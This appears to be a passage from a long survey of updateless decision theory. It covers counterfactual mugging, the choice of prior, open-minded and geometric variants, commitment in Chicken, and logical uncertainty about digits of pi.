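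Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way to use proof search to work out a policy's consequences. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each policy and looks for a proof that adopting the policy would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the mugging, let the outcome be the average of the heads and tails payoffs. The first outcome the agent considers is $4,950. If it can prove from Omega's code that the forecast always matches its own answer, it can prove that paying leads to this outcome, so it pays.

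The agent does not have to identify every copy or forecast of itself in advance, because it searches for proofs about the whole environment, which take them into account. The method works only where suitable proofs exist, and an ideal version would have to determine whether a proof exists before finding one, which no ordinary computer can always do. It can also misjudge which policy would be best for some other, simpler program. If that program always returns the same answer, the method can prove that it never returns a different one, and any conclusion then follows from the false assumption that it does. Soares and Fallenstein note that this failure does not arise when the method evaluates itself.

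The rules still need a prior, which none of them supplies. In his program, Wei Dai wrote the two weights of 0.5 into the statement of the agent's goal, taking them from Nesov's description of the coin as fair.

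## Which earlier state of knowledge should decide

In Nesov's story, the agent learns that the coin landed heads at the same moment as it learns that the coin is fair, Omega is honest, and nobody else is handing out money. The last three facts appear to supply the prior that these rules need, but telling the agent to decide as if it did not know the result does not specify how much else it should pretend not to know.

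### A predictor that rewards refusal

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* exposed this gap by inventing No-mega, a predictor as trustworthy as Omega that never asks for anything. It works out what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for $100, and it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have refused. The reader then imagined a box. With probability *p*, No-mega comes out when the agent opens it. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and plays the usual game. Before the agent opens the box, its two policies are worth

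paying: (1 − *p*) × $4,950

refusing: *p* × $10,000.

Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331, which means Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and Omega announces heads. The agent's decision now depends on which of these facts it uses to weight the branches.

| What the agent takes as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
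|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega came out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega came out and the coin landed heads | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The familiar argument for paying uses the middle row. An agent that sets aside more or less of what it knows than in that row refuses to pay.

One participant replied that once Omega has appeared, the chance that it exists is about 1, so the agent can ignore No-mega. Another objected that this is updating. The objection seems right. The agent's answer to Omega affects what it would receive in both the branch with No-mega and the branch with the $10,000. If it may dismiss the first branch because Omega appeared, it needs a reason why it may not dismiss the second because the coin landed heads.

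Evidence against No-mega doesn't solve the problem either. Even if Omega proves to the agent that there is no No-mega in the agent's world, there may be another branch in which No-mega appears, proves that there is no Omega, and rewards the agent if it would have refused to pay Omega. An agent that pays because of the first proof misses the $10,000 reward in that other branch. Nesov accepted that Omega would have to show that No-mega had been improbable all along.

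### Reasons to give No-mega little weight

A defender of paying therefore has to look to the prior. One suggestion is that No-mega has an equally likely opposite, Yes-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega. If the prior probabilities of Omega, Yes-mega and No-mega are *m*, *y* and *n*, paying is better when

4,950*m* + 10,000*y* > 10,000*n*.

If *y* equals *n*, Yes-mega and No-mega cancel out, and only Omega affects the decision. But *y* and *n* may differ, and even a small difference can matter if the prizes are large. If Yes-mega and No-mega each offered $1 billion, the agent should refuse once *n* exceeded *y* by about five millionths of *m*.

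Another suggestion is to use a prior that favors simplicity, such as one that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. A full description of No-mega has to include how the agent would respond to Omega, so it should be longer than a description of Omega alone. One extra digit would make Omega twice as likely as No-mega, which is just short of the ratio needed to justify paying, and two digits would be enough. A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* similarly argues that an agent with a broad prior should pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. This may be correct, but it is a much less secure reason to pay than the fairness of the coin.

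Nesov preferred to exclude No-mega by stipulation. If you can add a predictor to a thought experiment, you can reverse its verdict, for example by having the predictor reward people who would betray their twin in a prisoner's dilemma. So he recommended keeping what the agent knows about the game and setting aside only the result of the toss. He admitted that there is no deep reason to stop there. A completely updateless agent would also set aside the description of the game, but keeping it leaves a problem that one can calculate. This is a good way to define a puzzle, but it doesn't tell an agent outside the puzzle how much knowledge to set aside.

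### Conditioning on some facts and not others

An agent that takes the middle row's position is partially updateless. It conditions on some of what it has learned and sets the rest aside. Let *K* be the facts it conditions on. It ranks each policy *f* by

value of *f* given *K* = sum over all *s* of P(*s* | *K*) × *u*(*s*, *f*),

where *s* is a way things might be and *u*(*s*, *f*) is the payoff there if the agent follows *f*. It then performs the action that the best policy assigns to everything it has observed, including the facts outside *K*. Those facts still help to select its action, but they don't change how much each branch counts.

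An agent is fully updateless if *K* is empty and updateful if *K* contains everything it has observed. Infinitely many positions lie between these extremes, and one is further back than another if its *K* contains only part of the other's. Some positions can't be ordered this way. If one agent conditions on Omega's appearance but ignores the toss, and another does the reverse, neither position is further back.

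Using an earlier state of knowledge lets the agent take account of more branches, which it must do to collect rewards like Omega's. It also makes the agent depend more on the weights its prior gave those branches. Using a later state reduces this dependence but makes the agent less stable. Before it learned a fact in *K*, it might have wanted to bind itself to ignore that fact, because some predictor could make an offer about it. Only a fully updateless agent never expects, under its own prior, to gain from binding itself.

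Some earlier state of knowledge always has to determine which later facts count. If an agent examines all its evidence before deciding what to ignore, then after seeing heads it can work out that it will keep $100 if it includes heads in *K*, so it will include heads. It can avoid this only by choosing *K* in a way that doesn't depend on what it has seen. But then it has in effect fixed *K* in advance, using whatever it believed at that earlier time.

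### When the prior is wrong

Deciding from the earliest possible state of knowledge would at least be a definite rule. Its main drawback is that a fully updateless agent keeps choosing by its prior, however poor, even after becoming certain that it was wrong about something.

Demski illustrated this in 2024 with an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in a world run by lizards. The lizards pay a reward of *R* dollars to anyone who would behave updatefully on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100. By its prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and refusing is worth 0.5 × *R*, so it refuses if *R* is more than $4,950. It will still refuse after forty years on Earth without seeing a lizard, whereas an updateful agent would have stopped taking the lizard world into account on its first day.

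Wei Dai doubted that this was a special problem for updateless agents. An updateful agent might avoid apples all its life because it believes in a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating them. Wei Dai thought that a reasonable prior would give such beings little weight for either kind of agent. Demski replied that an updateless agent has both the apple problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to solve. After another reader suggested that lizards with the opposite tastes might cancel the first ones out, Demski weakened his claim that a broad prior would probably stop an updateless agent from learning. He now held only that remote possibilities would often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own branch.

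His other example involves no unusual beings apart from Omega. After the coin lands heads, Omega collects its $100, then returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent that would have kept paying after heads. The coin was fair, so judged by the prior, each payment looks as good as the first. Over fifty years, an agent that always pays hands over $260,000 for a one-in-two chance of receiving $26 million, which it had already lost when the coin landed heads.

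Wei Dai found this result acceptable, but many people who would pay once will feel less sure by the hundredth week. Demski suggested a condition that would let the agent stop. At time *t*, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have held at an earlier time *f*(*t*), had it conditioned normally. The function *f* can lag well behind the present, but it has to increase without limit, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account. For example, an agent that always used its beliefs from 52 weeks earlier would pay Omega for the first 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then refuse. Under the agent's original prior, this policy is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, but it gives up the gains from all later weeks.

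Demski did not claim that rationality requires this condition. Its obvious drawback is that the agent could have foreseen that it would stop paying and would have wanted to prevent this. A ten-year lag would suit the original prior better than a one-week lag, but the shorter lag would limit the damage if that prior was mistaken. The agent can't compare these risks without relying on some prior.

### Possibilities that the earlier self never considered

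An agent may also have had no earlier opinion to consult. Before Omega appeared, it might never have thought about predictors who reward people for what they would have done. Learning that such predictors are possible is different from learning how a coin landed, because the agent already had a probability for each side of the coin but now has to add a possibility that was missing from its prior. Philosophers call this awareness growth.

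Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), proposed a rule for choosing the prior. Whenever an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it can conceive of now. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then switches to the one that ranks highest under this revised prior. The agent doesn't condition the revised prior on what it has observed since the start.

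They demonstrate the rule with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each chooses to dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first, and she sees his move before she makes hers. She gets −10 if both dare, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only he does. He will dare if her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, but he will swerve if her policy is to dare whatever he does, so she adopts the second policy.

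Then her opponent dares. This makes Alice think, for the first time, of a crazy type of driver who dares whatever she is going to do. An updateful agent would swerve now, because −1 is better than −10. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new idea, stick to its plan and crash. An open-minded Alice asks what probability *c* she should have given to meeting a crazy driver. By that prior, her policies are worth

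always daring: −10*c*

swerving if he dares: −1,

so she swerves if *c* is more than 0.1. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, always daring is worth −5, and she swerves.

Open-mindedness doesn't always prevent a crash. If she thinks *c* should have been 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. Yet a normal driver would have predicted this and swerved, so she can tell the driver in front of her is crazy and she is about to crash. Like the agent after heads, she accepts a loss in her own branch, here 9 points, because the policy does well in branches she knows are not actual.

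The rule also lets normal drivers exploit her. If she would set *c* above 0.1, a normal driver can dare in order to make her think of crazy drivers, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues considered a more guarded rule, under which the agent doesn't revise its policy if that would expose it to such manipulation. But in this game the guarded Alice has to keep daring, which has an expected payoff of −5 under her revised prior if the two types are equally likely. They show that no rule can always avoid both faults, and they prefer to risk being exploited.

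Other updateless agents defer to their earlier selves. A comment in the discussion of *open minded updatelessness* argues that when Alice's earlier priors differ from the priors she should have had, the priors she should have had are a better guide than those of a less aware self. This also helps with Nesov's problem, in which the agent learns of the game and the result of the toss at the same time. The agent can ask how likely it should have considered Omega, No-mega and a fair coin landing heads. Hearing that the coin landed heads doesn't by itself make it aware of a new possibility, because anyone who can imagine a coin toss can imagine both results. An open-minded agent therefore still pays if its revised prior makes Omega likely enough compared with No-mega.

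To apply the rule, an agent has to work out what its prior should have been, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. According to a view called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that considered one old hypothesis twice as likely as another should continue to do so after it thinks of a third. Critics object that discovering the third might be evidence about the other two. Even if the view is right, it doesn't determine how likely the new hypothesis is, and whether Alice swerves depends on that probability.

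De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that standard Bayesian theory can handle awareness growth without amendment, by treating it as a refinement of the possibilities the agent already had. Adding hypotheses later can also interfere with learning. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* finds that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal for adding them loses a standard guarantee that an agent's beliefs will almost surely converge on the true hypothesis. The paper's own, more forward-looking version keeps a form of this guarantee.

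### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness concerned mistaken weights as much as missing possibilities. He imagined designers who want an AI system to choose policies by the prior that humans really have, but who can't tell which of two priors that is. If using one prior would be disastrous by the standards of the other, the designers will want the system to find out which is correct and use it, rather than average the two for ever. Demski thought that people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

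The essay had no formula for this, but *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) supplied one. Its example is a superintelligent machine that has to learn whether humans value either rainbows or puppies. The machine's prior gives each a probability of one half, but the machine will be able to tell which is true within seconds of starting up. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies.

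The machine's best policy depends on whether people care about worlds other than their own. Demski calls a hypothesis that they do a "nosy neighbor". Under such a hypothesis, humans who value puppies also want puppies to exist in the world where humans value rainbows. Demski argues that such hypotheses are hard to rule out, because one world can contain a detailed simulation or a mathematical description of another.

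| Policy | Prior value if people care only about their own world | Prior value if people care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Make puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people in each world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless machine gives people what they value, just as an updateful one would. In the second, it fills both worlds with rainbows, even after learning that the people in its world want puppies.

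Geometric UDT treats the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses and has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses.
2. Work out what each hypothesis would expect, by its own standards, if the machine were updateful. This is the fallback if the hypotheses fail to agree.
3. Choose the policy that maximises the product, over all hypotheses *H*, of [EU(policy | *H*) − EU(fallback | *H*)].

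The last step applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way in game theory to divide the gains from an agreement. No hypothesis should end up worse off than under its fallback. In Demski's example, the machine can't make one hypothesis better off without making the other worse off, so it stays with the fallback and gives people what they value.

A trade becomes possible if each thing is twice as easy to make in the world where people don't value it. Filling a world with rainbows is then worth 100 in rainbow-world and 200 in puppy-world, and filling a world with puppies is worth 45 in puppy-world and 90 in rainbow-world.

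| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Prior value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people in each world value (fallback) | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 200 | 90 | 145 | 4,500 |
| Make rainbows in both worlds | 300 | 0 | 150 | −9,000 |
| Make puppies in both worlds | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | −9,000 |

An ordinary updateless machine makes rainbows everywhere, and puppy-lovers get nothing. Geometric UDT chooses the exchange, which gives each hypothesis twice its fallback. An ordinary updateless agent would make the same choice if its prior gave rainbows a probability between about 0.18 and 0.47. Demski describes his proposal as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one.

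cousin_it objected that, if people really care about both worlds equally, the machine should simply make whatever is cheapest. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds express a preference for both things. But they are supposed to express uncertainty about which of the two people truly value, and he wants a policy that protects those values whichever they are. This reply appeals to a guarantee for each hypothesis, while cousin_it's objection appeals to the average over both, so anyone who accepts ordinary updateless choice has some reason to side with cousin_it.

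Demski acknowledges that the product can't rise above zero when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any policy that gains under one loses under the other. The product then gives no guidance, even if some policies would gain under all the other hypotheses. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs. He suggests that it might be enough for a policy to gain under a winning coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the true one. A reader also noticed that the product is positive when a policy loses under two hypotheses, so the rule has to exclude such policies explicitly.

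In Nesov's problem, the rule's answer depends on its first step, which is to divide the prior into hypotheses. Suppose that heads and tails are separate hypotheses and that the fallback is to refuse. With a policy of paying, the agent loses $100 under heads and gains $10,000 under tails. Since the policy brings no gain under heads, the agent keeps its money. If a single hypothesis covers both sides of a fair toss, however, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. The division therefore determines what knowledge the agent sets aside, but the rule doesn't say how to divide the prior. In the symmetric mugging, a policy of always paying gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent pays under either division.

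The fallback matters just as much. In 2024, Demski considered an agent that starts with $500 and meets Omega five times about the same coin. Suppose that it maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. If it pays *k* times, this product is

(500 − 100*k*) × (500 + 10,000*k*),

which is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays twice. This calculation measures each side's gain from a fallback of having no money at all. With the fallback that Demski chose in 2025, each side would start from the $500 that it keeps by refusing, and heads would again veto every payment.

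LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still presents the idea as an aim. The approach "seeks to combine the advantages" of updateless and updateful choice by letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

### Planning from present knowledge

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, doubts that an agent should decide from an earlier state of knowledge at all. Wyeth asked many people who work on updateless theories how far back they would go and found no agreement. The most demanding answer is to go back to before the agent existed, because someone may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would have known only what pure reason could establish about the universe.

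Wyeth traces the trouble to an attachment to consistency. Bayesian theory requires an agent's beliefs at any one time to be consistent, and conditioning extends this requirement to beliefs at different times. Consistency alone doesn't make a prior accurate, but Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent takes consistency further by always choosing its actions according to its earliest beliefs, so later evidence can't make up for a bad prior.

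Wyeth suggests instead that an agent should use EDT to choose policies for the future, based on everything it knows now. The agent that Stastny calls Son of EDT takes this approach, which deals well with any predictor that the agent could anticipate. It also fits the way people discuss decision theory, since they use what they have learned about the world to decide what sort of agent would do well in it. But it gives an agent born into Nesov's problem no reason to pay.

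The approach also doesn't fully escape the problem of poor priors. If the agent can rewrite itself from the moment it is created, it may bind itself permanently while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth thinks nobody should give a new agent that power unless they can safely undo the result. The approach may work better if the agent has to do much reasoning before it sees any point in modifying itself, because it will have learned more by then. Wyeth concedes that the outcome may be a patchwork of rules rather than a clean theory, but stops short of saying that no useful general theory of rationality exists. The part that can be unified might look much like EDT, and the rest like Son of EDT.

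### Committing before learning about an opponent

An agent that interacts with other agents has a reason to commit early, even if its prior is poor. In this version of Chicken, neither player predicts perfectly, and each can learn something about the other by investigating or just by thinking. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player dares | Other player swerves |
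|---|---|---|
| Dare | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Swerve | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In the game of Chicken, a player that responds optimally to whatever it learns will swerve once it knows that its opponent will dare. An opponent who realises this will dare. The first player could have avoided this by committing to dare before it learned anything. Macé and colleagues worry that the pressure to commit could lead early AI systems to do so before they have thought of the relevant possibilities.

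Suppose that each player gives a probability *c* to the other's having already committed itself to daring. Each also assumes that an uncommitted opponent will notice a commitment and swerve, and that two uncommitted players will both swerve. The options are then worth

committing now: −10*c*

waiting: −1 × *c* − 0.5 × (1 − *c*) = −0.5 − 0.5*c*.

Committing is better if *c* is below 1/19, or about 0.053. If both players put *c* at 0.02, each values committing at −0.2 and waiting at −0.51. Both then commit and end up with −10 each. Each player chose the best option by its own prior but was wrong about a fact that a little more thought might have revealed. Thinking more is also risky, though, because a player that works out that its opponent has committed, and responds sensibly, is the one that swerves.

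Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents are afraid of information, since such an agent responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted. The only exception he allows is when someone accepts a loss in order to punish agents for knowing things. He is right about what an updateless agent does when it receives news. For example, it may dare even after learning that its opponent will dare, if its policy requires that.

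The agent's prior still has to determine when its actions should depend on what it learns. An opponent can exploit an agent whose actions depend on the opponent's commitment, but an agent that ignores the commitment may end up in conflict with an opponent that made the same choice. Two updateless agents with different priors can adopt incompatible policies and may keep them even after learning more about each other.

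Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to avoid such outcomes and settle on bargains that neither could improve on without harming the other. Greater intelligence would help an agent find such a bargain, but it would also help each side find ways to get slightly more than its share. Since the opponent would be growing more intelligent too, reaching a bargain would not necessarily become easier, just as no amount of skill at Go makes it easy to beat a copy of oneself.

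A possible remedy is to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose the players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth −0.5 to each on average. An agent can offer the coin toss and adopt a policy of daring with probability *d* against anyone who rejects it and always dares. The bully then expects −10*d*, which is worse than −0.5 if *d* is more than 0.05. At *d* = 0.06, the bully expects −0.6, and the agent expects −1.54 instead of the −1 it would get by always swerving. This extra loss is modest if the threat usually works. The policy fails against a crazy driver, who is indifferent to the threat, and it can also fail when two agents disagree about what is fair, because each will see the other as the bully.

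Unequal roles create another disagreement about which earlier state of knowledge an agent should choose from. Suppose that two copies of an agent, each interested only in its own money, play a game in which only one has a choice: it can give up $10 so that the other receives $100. If a coin toss assigns the roles and the agent chooses its policy before the toss, a policy of giving has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 for each copy. An agent that takes its role as known, and is updateless only about what it learns afterwards, keeps the $10. Before the toss, it would have wanted to replace that rule with one that chooses as if the roles were still unassigned. But if one copy was always going to be the giver, it could never have expected to receive the $100, and it would give up the $10 only if it chose from a state of ignorance that it had never been in.

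## When the coin is a mathematical fact

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin toss with the question of whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that it predicts would have paid if the digit had been even. Omega has already worked out the digit, but at first the agent has not.

The agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a settled mathematical fact that it hasn't worked out. It has no reason to favour either parity, so it gives each a probability of 1/2, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If the agent calculates the digit before Omega asks for the money, it finds that the digit is 8. Its probability for "even" then rises from 1/2 to 1, and paying is worth −$100.

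The sums haven't changed, but the argument for paying is harder to state. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but the 10,000th digit of pi is even and could never have been odd. A theory that recommends paying therefore needs an account of what would have followed if a false mathematical statement had been true.

The earlier point of view also differs, because before the toss the agent had seen less than it has now, whereas before the calculation it had only reasoned less. An agent can ignore how a coin landed and still draw every conclusion from the rest of what it knows. But if it ignores the digit and keeps the definition of pi, it can calculate the digit again, so it must also ignore some of its own reasoning.

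### What Omega has to forecast

Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must then predict what the agent would have done on finding that it was even, and this prediction is ambiguous if the agent can calculate the digit itself. Omega might only imagine telling the agent that the digit is even. An agent that did the calculation would then discover that the digit was odd and realise that it was inside a forecast. A policy of paying only in that situation would earn $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose nothing if it is even.

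Nesov closed this loophole by having Omega alter the agent's calculation as well as the message. His example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Omega replaces the result of the agent's calculation with "even" and works out what the rest of the agent's program would do.

| Agent's policy when told that the digit is even | Value if Omega alters only the message | Value if Omega also alters the calculation |
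|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if its own calculation gives "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

The alteration is easy to imagine when a single routine supplies the digits of pi. Readers asked what Omega would do with more basic facts, such as whether 0 is even. One wondered what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would get 30 + 8 = 38, but someone who multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9. Nesov answered that the question makes sense only when it refers to a particular step in a particular program. Another reader concluded that what an agent would do if 1 were even depends on the details of Omega's method. An agent that knew the method would then rewrite itself to suit that method, and no way of deciding would be stable against every possible Omega.

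An agent that meets this sort of Omega might also doubt its own arithmetic. If its calculation gives "even", either the digit is even or the agent is inside one of Omega's forecasts, where Omega has altered the calculation. The agent then doesn't know the digit, so it has the same reason to pay as an agent that might be a simulation. As before, this gives an agent that is sure of its arithmetic no reason to pay.

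How Omega chooses the question also matters. Someone who knows pi can take $100 from every payer by asking only about even digits, and a hundred such questions would cost a payer $10,000. Payers therefore have to assume that Omega chose the question without regard to the answer. One way to guarantee this is for Omega to pick the digit's position at random. The answer could then have been either "even" or "odd", because Omega might have picked a different position, and the problem is again an ordinary counterfactual mugging. One participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) thought that an agent should pay such an Omega even if the answer turned out to be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The problem is harder when Omega was always going to ask about this one digit.

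### A bargain over a digit of pi

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) uses stakes that make the case for paying look stronger. An agent that values only paperclips learns from Omega that a distant digit of pi is even, and confirms this for itself. Because the digit is even, Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put the agent in control. Had the digit been odd, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and an agent that values only staples would have been in control. (In Wei Dai's version, odd and even are reversed.) The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap control before they knew the digit.

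Under the probabilities it assigned before learning the digit, the paperclip-maker expects 0.5 × 10²⁰ paperclips with the swap, ten billion times the 0.5 × 10¹⁰ it expects without one. Now that it knows the digit, it would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips by handing over control and gain none.

One participant argued that the paperclip-maker should keep everything, because agents that coordinate across branches need to set aside only the information they don't share. An agent and its counterpart in the other branch see different coin results, but everyone who calculates a digit of pi gets the same answer. Both parties may therefore use the digit to conclude that one of the two worlds doesn't exist. This is the best argument for using every mathematical fact one can prove. A refuser who worries about other branches may wonder whether a coin landed tails in some other world, but the digit of pi is the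 same in every world.

Wei Dai replied with a case set earlier, before the paperclip-maker can calculate the digit. Omega explains the arrangement and offers to replace the paperclip-maker with a program that will later hand over control. Accepting seems right because it greatly raises the expected number of paperclips. But an agent that accepts is rejecting in advance the decision it would otherwise make. The other participant changed sides more than once and ended up not knowing what the right decision was, and Wei Dai admitted to similar uncertainty.

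He also had in mind a practical case in which two people jointly building an AI might give it a weighted average of their goals now, or have it set the weights later, when it knows more about how efficiently it can achieve each goal. Weights fixed now will probably look wrong later, but if they wait, one of them may lose a bargain that both would have accepted before learning this.

### Setting mathematical knowledge aside

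Another participant turned Wei Dai's reply into a general argument. In it, an agent can't calculate the digit but has to write a program that can. The program will face Omega, and the agent will receive whatever the program earns. The agent must decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 on odd and loses $100 on even. An agent that bets on unknown digits at all will accept. If an agent following a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to do, the program should pay even after calculating the digit.

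Someone objected that once the program is asked, it can infer that the digit is even, so from its position there is nothing left to bet on. That is true, but the agent that writes the program is still betting, and the argument was about whether the decision should be made from the program's position or the agent's.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that an updateless agent may need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after it has proved or refuted them. Such an agent would keep accepting bargains that help its counterparts in impossible worlds, even worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. Many people who would pay when the coin is a distant digit will not go nearly that far. The agent also can't set aside all of its mathematical knowledge, because it needs some to compare policies. If it ignored all arithmetic, it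 couldn't work out that paying is worth $4,950.

A usable rule would therefore ignore a calculation in some decisions and rely on it in others. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which came out of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the goal as an agent that pays Omega but calculates the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Suppose the agent wins $100 if it picks the right side of the bet and loses $100 if it picks the wrong one. By the early probabilities, guessing is worth $0 on average, while calculating the digit before choosing a side is worth $100.

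The workshop settled on a method that uses several theories, each of which adds a guess to ordinary arithmetic, such as "the billionth digit of pi is even". One of the guesses is false, so its theory is inconsistent and anything follows from it. But the contradiction is hard to reach, because a proof of it has to be long enough to calculate the digit. To evaluate a program that it might run next, the agent samples valid proofs at random from these theories, with probabilities that depend on their length. It keeps the proofs that show what utility it would get by running the program, and averages those utilities. A program that pays Omega does well under the guess that the digit is odd, and a program that calculates before betting does well under both guesses.

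This gives the wanted answers provided that the agent starts with suitable weights for the theories and the digit is harder to work out than the agent's own behaviour. A participant in the 2012 discussion had already asked why an agent should lose its reward merely because someone finds a very short proof about the digit. The participant suggested that perhaps a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

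### Prices for unproved statements

All these proposals need probabilities for statements that nobody has proved yet. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it requires an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. *Logical Induction* instead uses a market, where the probability of a statement is the price of a note that pays $1 if someone proves it. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices with a strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation required does not grow too fast. Exploiting the prices roughly means making unlimited profits from them without risking unlimited losses.

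This condition implies that if the late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to give about 10% to each possible value of a particular late digit, and so about 50% to that digit being even. The inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them, such as that a certain program's outputs always fall within some range. In the long run, its probabilities are consistent with the logical relations between statements.

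An early inductor can also supply a version of the missing counterfactual. While the inductor still gives "odd" a probability of 50%, the agent can condition on "odd" as it would on tails, and ask how likely Omega would then be to forecast payment. This resembles the evidential conditioning that Wei Dai reportedly hopes for. But conditioning stops being informative once the inductor has worked out the digit and gives "odd" a probability close to zero.

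The longer the inductor runs, the more proofs it takes into account. If the digit is even, the price of "even" eventually passes 99 cents, and from then on a policy of paying has a negative value. An agent that always uses the latest prices is in effect updating on the results of its own reasoning, so after enough computation it refuses to pay, even though it has observed nothing new.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a small problem that isolates the difficulty. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful considers the two equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. If the reward is *R* dollars, the policy of taking the $5 only when the bit is 0 has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 ×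 (10 + *R*) dollars under the predictor's probabilities. This is better than always taking the $10 if *R* is more than 5. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 sees only a choice between $5 and $10.

Deleting the digit from a list of known facts wouldn't undo this updating. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a predictor that favours sequences with short descriptions. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. A powerful predictor of this kind will therefore be nearly certain of the next digit even if it hasn't been told that the sequence is pi.

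An inductor also won't normally want to stop thinking early. *UDT1.01: Essential Miscellanea*, a post in Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series (2024), explains why by applying an argument like Good's about free information to further thinking. The argument assumes that an action chosen today is worth no more than the agent will, on average, judge it to be worth tomorrow. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption, because the reward depends on a commitment that the agent would see no point in keeping once it knew the digit.

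### How long the earlier self may think

If an agent shouldn't use all its mathematical knowledge or ignore all of it, it could leave the decision to an earlier self that has done a fixed amount of reasoning. That self would also decide how to use any later results. *UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* introduces the idea with two offers from Omega, one about the trillionth digit of pi and the other about the third. Diffractor feels that one should pay in the first case and might as well keep the money in the second. Setting the cutoff at whatever the agent now knows would be a mistake, because the agent would then lose by learning more digits.

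Diffractor gives a second reason to value simple early reasoning. A weak agent may refuse to cooperate with a strong one unless it can follow the strong agent's reasons for cooperating. If the strong agent simulates the weak one in full and sees it refuse, the strong agent refuses too, and both lose. The strong agent might have done better by deferring to its own simple early beliefs.

Diffractor proposes letting the early self think about each question for a time proportional to the question's length. Omega needs only about a dozen digits to name the trillionth digit of pi, so the early self gets very little time, leaves the probability at 1/2 and pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self can tell at once from the last digit, so it refuses to pay.

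Diffractor points out an odd side effect of the rule. Omega could refer to the billionth digit as the "1 + 1 + 1 + …"th and spend several months finishing the sentence. The early self would then have enough time to calculate the digit, and would keep its money. The decision can therefore depend on how Omega names the digit, even when the digit and the stakes are the same.

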